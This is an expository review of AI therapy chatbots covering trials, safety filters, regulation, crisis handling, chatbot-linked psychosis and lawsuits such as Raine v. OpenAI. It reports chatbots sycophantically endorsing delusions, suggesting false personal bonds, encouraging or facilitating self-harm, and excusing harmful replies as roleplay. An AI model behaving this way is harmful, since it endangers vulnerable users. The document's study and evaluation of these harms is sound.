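For an adult who has talked to the same character for two years, the stored chats are a private record and also much of what makes the character familiar. Deleting them would protect the user from a buyer they never chose, but could end the relationship. Transferring them would keep the relationship going, but would give the new owner everything the user has confided, including what might be most useful for selling them a subscription. Instead of deciding for everyone, the court could require the buyer to ask each adult before taking over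 their chats, and to let those who refuse download a copy before deletion. Some users will never answer, and deleting their chats after a reasonable wait would be the safer default, since they have shown no sign of wanting the character back.

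## Chatbots as therapists, and the standards of care

When a therapist sells a practice, whoever takes over the patients' records must also keep them confidential. Patients can also expect a therapist to have trained for the job and to answer to a licensing board if something goes wrong. When a chatbot does similar work, it is often unclear who owes the user these protections.

### Three kinds of chatbot therapy

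Suppose a man gets a curt email from his manager and writes, "I'm useless and I'm going to be sacked."

A scripted therapy chatbot chooses its replies from text that people wrote in advance. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Woebot, which uses cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to test and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Woebot asks users how they feel and why, sums up the problem and checks that it has understood them. It then starts an exercise in which they write down the thought, look for the error in it (such as predicting a disaster from one email) and work out a fairer one. If they report a good mood, Woebot instead asks for three things they are grateful for.

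A generative therapy chatbot uses a language model to write some or all of its replies, so it can respond to details that no script covers, such as the user's manager being curt with everyone. ChatMind, which Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, holds sessions of about 10 or 30 minutes. It asks what the problem is and what the user hopes for, then helps him find a small step, such as asking the manager for a short talk on Monday.

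A general-purpose assistant has no session plan, so it may comfort the man and draft a polite reply to the email without addressing the thought that he is useless. If he wants a CBT exercise, he has to know to ask for one.

Scripted chatbots are predictable but often misinterpret what users write. In the Woebot trial, users confirmed that the scripted version had understood their problem 69% of the time, compared with 98% for a version with generative features. But nobody can check in advance everything a generative chatbot might write. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) also describes hybrids, which use machine learning to interpret messages but keep scripted safeguards.

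### Where a therapist's duties have no clear counterpart

A licence shows patients that a therapist is competent enough to practise. Chatbots have no licence, but clinicians can grade their work. For a study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, the company Limbic gave 227 volunteers one session each with a human CBT therapist, a general language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software, which checks messages and guides the model's choice of technique. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by the medical device consultancy Innolitics, reports that 22 clinicians graded the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. On a scale made for human CBT therapists, Limbic's version averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the plain models, and it also scored higher than the human therapists.

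These grades measure how well a session reads, not whether the patient recovers. Grading a single session also can't show whether a therapist would notice in week six that a patient has stopped mentioning his wife.

Researchers at Brown University were much more critical of general models. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar and colleagues had seven trained peer counsellors chat with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to act as CBT therapists. Licensed psychologists then looked for breaches of professional standards in simulated sessions based on those chats. The study lists 15 risks, including reinforcing a user's harmful beliefs and using phrases such as "I understand" to suggest a bond that doesn't exist. It doesn't show how common each risk is.

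Moore and colleagues at Stanford (2025) gave models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 short descriptions of people with mental health conditions, and asked questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. A patient with schizophrenia who avoids confiding in people because of prejudice could meet the same prejudice in a chatbot. The researchers also found unsafe replies to messages suggesting suicidal thoughts or delusions, including some from products sold as therapy.

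The Brown and Stanford results are compatible with Limbic's, because Limbic's plain models also did much worse than its finished product. But developers have since replaced the models that both university studies tested, and Limbic's study included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are old too. None of the three studies gives a failure rate for the assistants people use in late 2026.

Therapists also sometimes have to challenge their patients, which is difficult for a model that tends to agree with users. Woebot's exercise partly avoids this problem by having the user find the flaw in his own thought, so the chatbot never has to contradict him.

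Confidentiality is a harder standard because it can conflict with safety. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an app that kept its memory of conversations on the student's phone. If the app detected a risk of self-harm, it stopped the model and showed crisis services, but the researchers couldn't read the chats or contact anyone. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which the company Spring Health did allow monitoring. When its safety program flagged a conversation, a clinician read it within two hours and could phone the user. The program flagged 10 of the 125 participants, and none needed a call. All ten had agreed to monitoring, but they lost some privacy and gained nothing from it. A human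 therapist faces the same conflict but can ask the patient what a remark meant before deciding whether to break confidentiality.

Continuity of care depends on the company that runs the chatbot, which can replace the underlying model between sessions. Limbic found that four different models performed more alike inside its software than on their own, so good software design may reduce the effect of such a change.

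Of a therapist's duties, accountability has the least clear equivalent for chatbots. A licensing board can stop a negligent therapist from practising, whereas a chatbot's user can at most complain to the company or sue it. One solution is to make a licensed person responsible for each patient. Limbic does this in Unpacked, an American service in which an AI voice gives therapy by telephone. Its clinicians review sessions and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* (2026).

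### What the treatment trials found

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). It tested Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth College, and used online advertisements to recruit adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a wellness app for students. The table gives the results of these trials and the two by Kuta and Campellone and their colleagues. A positive d means that the chatbot group did better.

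| Trial | Participants | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with symptoms | 4 weeks, then follow-up at 8 | Waiting list | Depression d about 0.85, anxiety 0.84, eating concerns 0.82 |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | No chatbot | Depression d = 0.47, anxiety 0.37 (could be chance) |
| Same trial | Same | Same | ChatGPT | No detectable difference on any measure |
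| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Positive mood d = 0.33, no detectable effect on depression or anxiety |
| Campellone and colleagues | 160 adults | 2 weeks | Scripted Woebot | Similar satisfaction and bond with the chatbot |

Therabot's effects are large. Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). That percentage is less informative than the effect size (d) because it includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

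In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT users also became less depressed than people without a chatbot (d = 0.44). ChatMind, the therapy product, therefore had no visible advantage over GPT-4o, which participants used as if it were a therapy chatbot. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the true difference could be roughly 0.4 in either direction. On a second depression questionnaire, the differences from the group without a chatbot were smaller (0.25 for ChatMind and 0.12 for ChatGPT), and both could be due to chance.

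The Woebot trial was about safety and user experience, and its authors all worked for Woebot Health. Two of the Flourish trial's authors work for Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. De Freitas also led the audit of companion apps in which Flourish was the only one without manipulative farewells. These ties are a good reason to want independent trials, though they don't make the results wrong.

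### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better a month later without treatment. A comparison group on a waiting list accounts for this, because its members have the same chance to recover. But they don't get the attention, reminders and hope that come with starting a treatment. They may put off other steps, such as seeing a doctor, because they expect help soon. They also know they have received nothing, which can affect how they answer a questionnaire.

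Suppose depression scores fall by 6 points with a chatbot, 2 points on a waiting list and 4 points among people who get the same reminders but only keep a diary. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the chatbot's effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.8 against the waiting list and 0.4 against the diary. Half of the benefit over the waiting list would then come from having something to do and receiving attention. Cachia and colleagues accept that such general engagement may explain some of their results.

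Pooled effects are smaller than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, combines ten studies with 1,301 people and finds a reduction in depression of 0.40. Eight studies of anxiety show almost no effect (0.03). *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) cites another analysis, of 18 studies with 3,477 people, that found reductions of 0.26 in depression and 0.19 in anxiety. Many comparison groups in that analysis received books or information instead of a place on a waiting list, which may partly explain the lower figures, as may the use of older and simpler chatbots.

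The 18-study analysis also describes the effect on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy. None of the comparison groups it lists was assigned to face-to-face therapy, so the claim relies on comparing results from different trials. To test the claim, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to a full course with a chatbot or a therapist and follow both groups for months.

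Dropout also limits how far these results apply to ordinary users. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. University counsellors offered Safespace to 100 students, of whom 20 used it enough for the researchers to analyse and 6 completed the final survey. Spring Health kept 95% of its participants for two weeks, but it paid them up to $275. Depression and anxiety both fell by 0.32 in that pilot, which had no comparison group.

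### How products build in safety

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of these chatbots from 11 countries. The most common safety measure, used in 12 studies, was extra training on selected material such as counselling transcripts. Nine studies relied on written instructions to the model, such as to ask the questions of a depression test in a fixed order. In four, the chatbot looked up answers in a library that experts had checked.

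Training and instructions make a bad reply less likely but can't stop one that the model has already written. A smaller group of products therefore added separate checks. In the generative version of Woebot, one program screened each message for signs of danger and withheld flagged messages from the language model. A second caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. The model then wrote a reply under rules such as not diagnosing anyone, and further filters checked the reply before the user saw it.

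Company staff reviewed all 2,207 replies that the model generated in the trial and found no breach of these rules. But only 81 people used this version, so up to about 3.7% of users could still encounter a breach within two weeks (when none of n people is affected, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by n). The rules were also narrow. When one user said only that they were hungover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This reply was classed as undesirable but did not breach the rules.

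The filters make mistakes too. Limbic's check for harmful or legally problematic replies has an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines the share of bad replies the check catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If those two shares were equal, the check would miss 27 of every 100 bad replies. That is a reason to use several checks, though they may well miss some of the same replies.

Olisaeloka and colleagues found that people rarely supervised the conversations, that most plans for referring users in a crisis were underdeveloped, and that few studies tracked harm systematically. Supervision takes a lot of clinicians' time. If Spring Health's rate of alerts held among 100,000 users, clinicians would have to read about 8,000 flagged conversations every two weeks. A company could reduce this work by setting its program to raise fewer alerts, but the program would then miss more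 people in danger.

### Is imperfect help better than none?

Supporters of therapy chatbots often argue that many people can't get a therapist and would have nothing without a chatbot, which would do them some good and little harm. They conclude that it would be wrong to withhold chatbots until they are as good as therapists.

In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, estimates that there are 1,600 American patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who gave 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks, with 12 sessions for each patient, would treat 100 people a year and need 16 years to treat all 1,600. But the shortage of providers isn't the only reason people go without treatment. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people said they didn't need help, wanted to manage alone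 or were too busy. A chatbot might suit some of these people, whom more therapists would not help.

There is fair evidence that chatbots help somewhat with mild or moderate depression over a few weeks. The evidence is much weaker for people with severe or complicated illness, because many trials exclude them. The Spring Health pilot, for instance, excluded anyone with recent thoughts of self-harm or a serious mental illness. This is a sensible precaution in an early study, but it means the results can't justify offering the same product to everyone who lacks a therapist.

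Trials of this size also can't show that serious harm is rare. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents among 147 people, which is compatible with harm to as many as 2% of users. Defenders can fairly reply that going without treatment is dangerous too, and that patients are put on waiting lists without proof that waiting is safe. This argument holds only if the company then looks for harm among its users, and few of the reviewed products had systematic monitoring.

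The weakest premise in the argument for therapy chatbots is that their users would otherwise have no help. Most people who could download a therapy chatbot could also use ChatGPT, and many already do. A therapy product therefore has to treat people better than a general-purpose assistant does, or keep them safer. The only direct comparison among these trials found no difference in benefit, so for now the case for therapy products rests mainly on their safeguards and supervision.

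A chatbot can also displace better care. Unpacked takes part in a payment-for-results scheme run by Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the scheme's low rates are set almost as if providers will use new technology to cut costs. Using chatbots this way could extend treatment to people who would otherwise get none, but an insurer could also use them to save money by replacing therapists whom patients can now see.

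Chatbots may do the most good alongside human treatment. Im and Woo describe a study of 244 patients in group therapy in England's National Health Service. Patients who used Limbic's chatbot between sessions had a recovery rate 25 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The researchers did not assign the chatbot at random, so more motivated patients may have been more likely to use it. Still, patients in group therapy have a therapist who can notice when the chatbot isn't helping. The argument from scarcity is sound for people with milder problems and no realistic prospect of a therapist, provided that a person can step in, but it doesn't justify lower standards where therapists are available.

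### What regulators allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by GAO, Congress's investigative office. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, notes that the agency has cleared some digital treatments that don't hold conversations. One of them, Motivista, treats symptoms of schizophrenia and was cleared in July 2026.

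Unpacked is nevertheless on sale. It is part of TEMPO, an FDA pilot in which the agency chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while companies collect data on their patients. Harper says the company submitted nine peer-reviewed studies to get in. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices work. Innolitics's conclusion that the agency has accepted the evidence as sufficient for the market therefore does not mean the FDA has found Unpacked effective. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind, a second mental health company in the pilot, plans an app for use alongside therapy or medication.

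The FDA is still deciding on permanent rules. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports this approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device. That definition depends on a product's intended use. A product sold to treat depression meets it, while a general-purpose assistant usually doesn't, even if thousands of people use it as a therapist. The discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* (2026) from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

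Limbic was the first company in Britain to have a mental health AI product certified as a Class IIa medical device, a category for low- to medium-risk devices.

Some American states have set their own limits. A law that Illinois passed in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with patients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The wording appears to bar even a closely supervised service such as Unpacked, while a patient in Chicago can still ask ChatGPT for help with the same problem. The law protects people from products that pose as therapists, but it may also push some of them towards assistants that no clinician supervises.

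Nevada also restricts AI therapy. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and limits what companies may do with users' data. These rules may protect confidentiality better than a general-purpose assistant's terms of service, but they don't require a company to show that its treatment works.

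## Talk of suicide, self-harm and delusions

Someone who uses a general-purpose assistant as a therapist may tell it that they want to die. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. When no clinician is following the conversation, as in her case, help depends on whether the software detects the danger and how it responds.

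### From a warning sign to a referral

The first step is to detect the risk. The model may be trained to do this itself, or a separate program called a classifier may score each message for signs of danger.

When a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or acute distress, a chatbot should change how it replies and include a referral, such as the number of a crisis line. One of the therapy products that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed responded to any sign of suicidal thinking by taking ChatGPT out of the conversation and sending the user a prewritten message with crisis lines. OpenAI keeps a language model in the conversation. In September 2025 it began passing chats with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

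OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) introduces an optional feature that lets an adult name one trusted friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may notify that person if automated systems and then trained reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI has a similar alert for parents, but it failed in tests or in use, according to a report covered by Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

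### Where these steps fail

Language models detect risk best when people say plainly what they mean. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, a study from April 2026, GPT-4 and Claude identified the main risk in every written case. But their severity ratings matched people's ratings least closely for suicide and self-harm. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous or indirect wording.

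Some conversations may contain few obvious warning words. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died after using ChatGPT, said "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions. A program that searched for talk of death would not flag either word.

Safeguards can also weaken in long conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations to newer models. When it added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The paper uses GPT-5.4 to illustrate the effects of length.

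Fiction makes it hard to tell whether a user is at risk, because characters often talk about death. A chatbot that treats every dark story as an emergency will be useless to a novelist, but one that accepts the fiction too readily may miss a user who is really in danger. Moore and colleagues read the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open model, and found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as roleplay or metaphor.

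A chatbot that stores past conversations might take a vague remark more seriously if the user was in crisis last month. It might also repeat its earlier praise for a delusion in a new chat. *DelusionEval* did not test memory, so it can't show which effect is larger.

Even when a user openly expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, a chatbot may respond badly. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chatbot conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. They confirmed that 69 messages expressed such thoughts. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain after 66.2% of these messages, and discouraged self-harm or gave a referral after 56.4%. After 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Because these conversations had gone badly, the rates don't apply to ordinary users.

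### How many users are in danger?

OpenAI gave its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. By July 2026 it had nearly 1 billion, according to Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026), a Russian news report citing The Information.

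| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Out of 800 million | Out of 1 billion, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

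One person can appear in more than one row. The first row leaves out people who only hint at suicide. OpenAI warned that these shares might change materially as its methods improved.

The estimates also depend on the accuracy of a detector. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

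Suppose 1.5 million of a billion weekly users are in danger. The table compares two invented detectors.

| Invented detector | People in danger it finds | People in danger it misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95% of people in danger, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 1,425,000 | 75,000 | 9,985,000 | 12% |
| Finds 70% of people in danger, wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 1,050,000 | 450,000 | 998,500 | 51% |

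Seven out of eight of the first detector's alarms are false. If reviewing each flagged user took five minutes, the company would need about 24,000 full-time reviewers for the first detector and about 4,300 for the second, but the second would miss another 375,000 people every week.

A company can set different thresholds of evidence for different responses. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a chatbot can do that on weak evidence. A call to a relative or the police can do a great deal of harm if it is a mistake, so it should require stronger evidence and a human reviewer.

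### Privacy, free speech and protection

A woman may want to tell a chatbot that she sometimes thinks about dying, but not want anyone to call her mother. If she expects an alert, she may keep quiet, and the chatbot will have no reason to refer her to anyone. But if she confides only in a chatbot that keeps everything private, nobody who could help her in person will know.

OpenAI's trusted contact feature reduces this conflict by asking for consent in advance. It suits people who have someone to name as a contact, but a person determined to hide their distress from everyone they know may never turn it on.

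OpenAI doesn't rely on such consent when it thinks a user may hurt others. It said it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the reports were justified. It also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. That may deny a potential attacker useful information, but it also limits what a historian can learn from the chatbot.

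When a user talks about suicide, the chatbot also has to decide whether to continue the conversation. Refusing can leave someone alone just after they have disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time. Moore and colleagues point out in their study of chat logs that discussing these thoughts, and the feelings behind them, can help patients. But dwelling on fantasies of suicide may not help and could make things worse. Hours of sympathetic conversation could also take the place of a call to a friend. A chatbot can reasonably keep talking about the person's feelings while refusing any practical help with self-harm, and keep asking who could be with them that night.

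### Tests of crisis replies

The most direct ratings by clinicians come from OpenAI's October 2025 work, in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged 630 replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so this could be a fall from 40% to 19% or from 10% to 5%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer.

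The clinicians agreed with each other in 71 to 77% of cases across OpenAI's three areas of concern. Two people who each labelled a random half of the replies undesirable would agree 50% of the time. Even experts often differ about what a chatbot should have said, so a model can't satisfy all of them.

*DelusionEval*, from August 2026, tests newer models on 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model wrote a new reply to every user message, and GPT-5.1 then scored the replies.

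| Source of reply | Replies with delusional content | Replies that facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

Delusional content here includes endorsing a false belief and claiming to be conscious. GPT-5.4 produced much less of it than GPT-4o and discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations. But newer or larger models were not better at everything. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that produces little delusional content can also respond poorly in a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B had a low rate of delusional content (about 13%) but discouraged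 harm only 5.0% of the time.

GPT-4o improved on its own earlier conversations partly because the researchers picked stretches that had gone wrong, where a second attempt would usually look better. The original product may also have had a system prompt or stored memories that the test lacked, in which case the test may understate the danger to real users.

The scoring is another weakness. The study cites 77.9% agreement with human labels, but that figure matches the earlier study of chat logs, in which Gemini 3 Flash did the labelling. It is little evidence of how accurately GPT-5.1 judges replies, including those of other GPT models. The test also returns to the original transcript after every reply, so a good answer can never calm the user.

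### How agreement can strengthen a delusion

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite evidence against it. Suppose a man notices that several songs on the radio seem to refer to his life, and asks a chatbot whether someone could be sending him messages. The chatbot calls the pattern remarkable. His next message is more confident, and the chatbot's next reply can build on both his confidence and its own earlier agreement, so that twenty messages later they may be discussing who the sender is.

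Simple arithmetic shows why repeated agreement is misleading. Suppose he first gives the idea odds of one to a thousand and doubles them each time the chatbot agrees. After ten such replies he will think the idea about as likely to be true as false, because doubling ten times multiplies the odds by 1,024. His reasoning would be sound if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. But if it agrees either way, its replies are not evidence, and the odds should still be one to a thousand.

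Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar mechanism, in which a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) adds that a chatbot available all night can disturb sleep and encourage withdrawal from other people, both of which increase the risk of psychosis. Withdrawal also leaves fewer people to question the user's beliefs.

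The 19 users' chat logs fit this account. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. But people who are absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to express love and to keep writing, so the romantic messages may not have made the conversations longer.

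*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argued in April 2026 that this development can take days or weeks. A test of single replies may find nothing alarming in any of them.

### Psychiatric cases

Case reports describe individual patients in detail but are weak evidence about cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to a London emergency department with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies that suggested she had supernatural powers. But she had cold symptoms, a mild fever, confusion and total insomnia, so a physical illness was also a possible cause.

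In other cases, the illness or another cause clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have sustained his beliefs, or he may have turned to it because the medicine wasn't working. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose psychosis was brought on by drugs or another substance. The chatbot did not start his illness, but it supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could have made him harder to treat.

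### Patient records

Danish researchers searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. These included worse delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Other patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

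Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records up to April 2026 for 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) in whom chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. In 18 of them, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases.

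Seventeen of the 28 were having their first episode of psychosis, a much higher proportion than among patients who had used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possibility is that doctors ask new patients more questions about what they were doing before they fell ill.

Both counts probably miss many cases, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and write down the answers. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, which are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. This is a poor check, because the 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years, not of one week's users or of messages.

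Neither review can show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. People had delusions about radios and televisions long before they had them about AI, and some of these patients might have become just as ill with a different technology. The Danish researchers say their study doesn't establish a direct causal link. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, also concludes that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

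Simulated and replayed conversations can show what causes a chatbot's behaviour, but not whether that behaviour makes a person ill. For example, researchers can lengthen a conversation and see that the model endorses more delusions. In simulations described in the 2026 scoping review, chatbots reinforced delusions more when users expressed them subtly. This suggests that a person in the early stages of psychosis, who may only be wondering whether an idea is true, could get less resistance than someone who states it outright.

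Researchers could learn more about cause by asking every new patient about chatbot use, studying the chat logs of those who agree, and comparing how patients with similar symptoms fare over the following months. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, thinks enough is already known to urge people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. That advice is sensible even without proof of cause, because a patient loses little by avoiding long conversations about a delusion with a chatbot that tends to agree.

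### Raine v. OpenAI

Courts now face the same question about cause. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. He had first used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for schoolwork.

In their complaint, the parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither stopped the conversations nor alerted anyone. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its safeguards before his death by instructing the model to continue conversations about self-harm that it would once have refused.

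In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards.

Both sides' figures can be right, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. If the parents' account is correct, detection worked in this case, and the company failed in how it responded to the result. The family still has to show that the product contributed to his death, which is harder than showing that it gave bad replies.

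Many other suits have followed. Lawyers filed seven against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included delusions, dependency and suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

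## Children and teenagers who confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many minors confide in chatbots range from about one in eight to nearly two in three. The estimates come from surveys because chatbot companies, whose usage studies are meant to cover only adults, publish little about minors who do so. Very few of these minors become the subject of a lawsuit, as Adam Raine did.

### How many minors confide in chatbots

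The lowest estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Pew asked teenagers who used chatbots whether they had ever used one for each of eight purposes (Pew Research Center, 2026). One was to "get emotional support or advice", and 18% of the users, or 12% of all teenagers, said they had done so.

In a survey for the research organisation RAND, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked people aged 12 to 21 in the US if they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% had. In Canada, 21% of pupils at four Ontario school boards had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support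 may signal youth distress*.

Two other surveys used different questions. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, grouped company and comfort together with schoolwork in its survey, which NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, asked middle schoolers whether they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. He presented his results at an October conference, which Chatterjee covered for NPR in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) repeats them.

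| Who answered | When | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | September and October 2025 | Has ever used a chatbot to "get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
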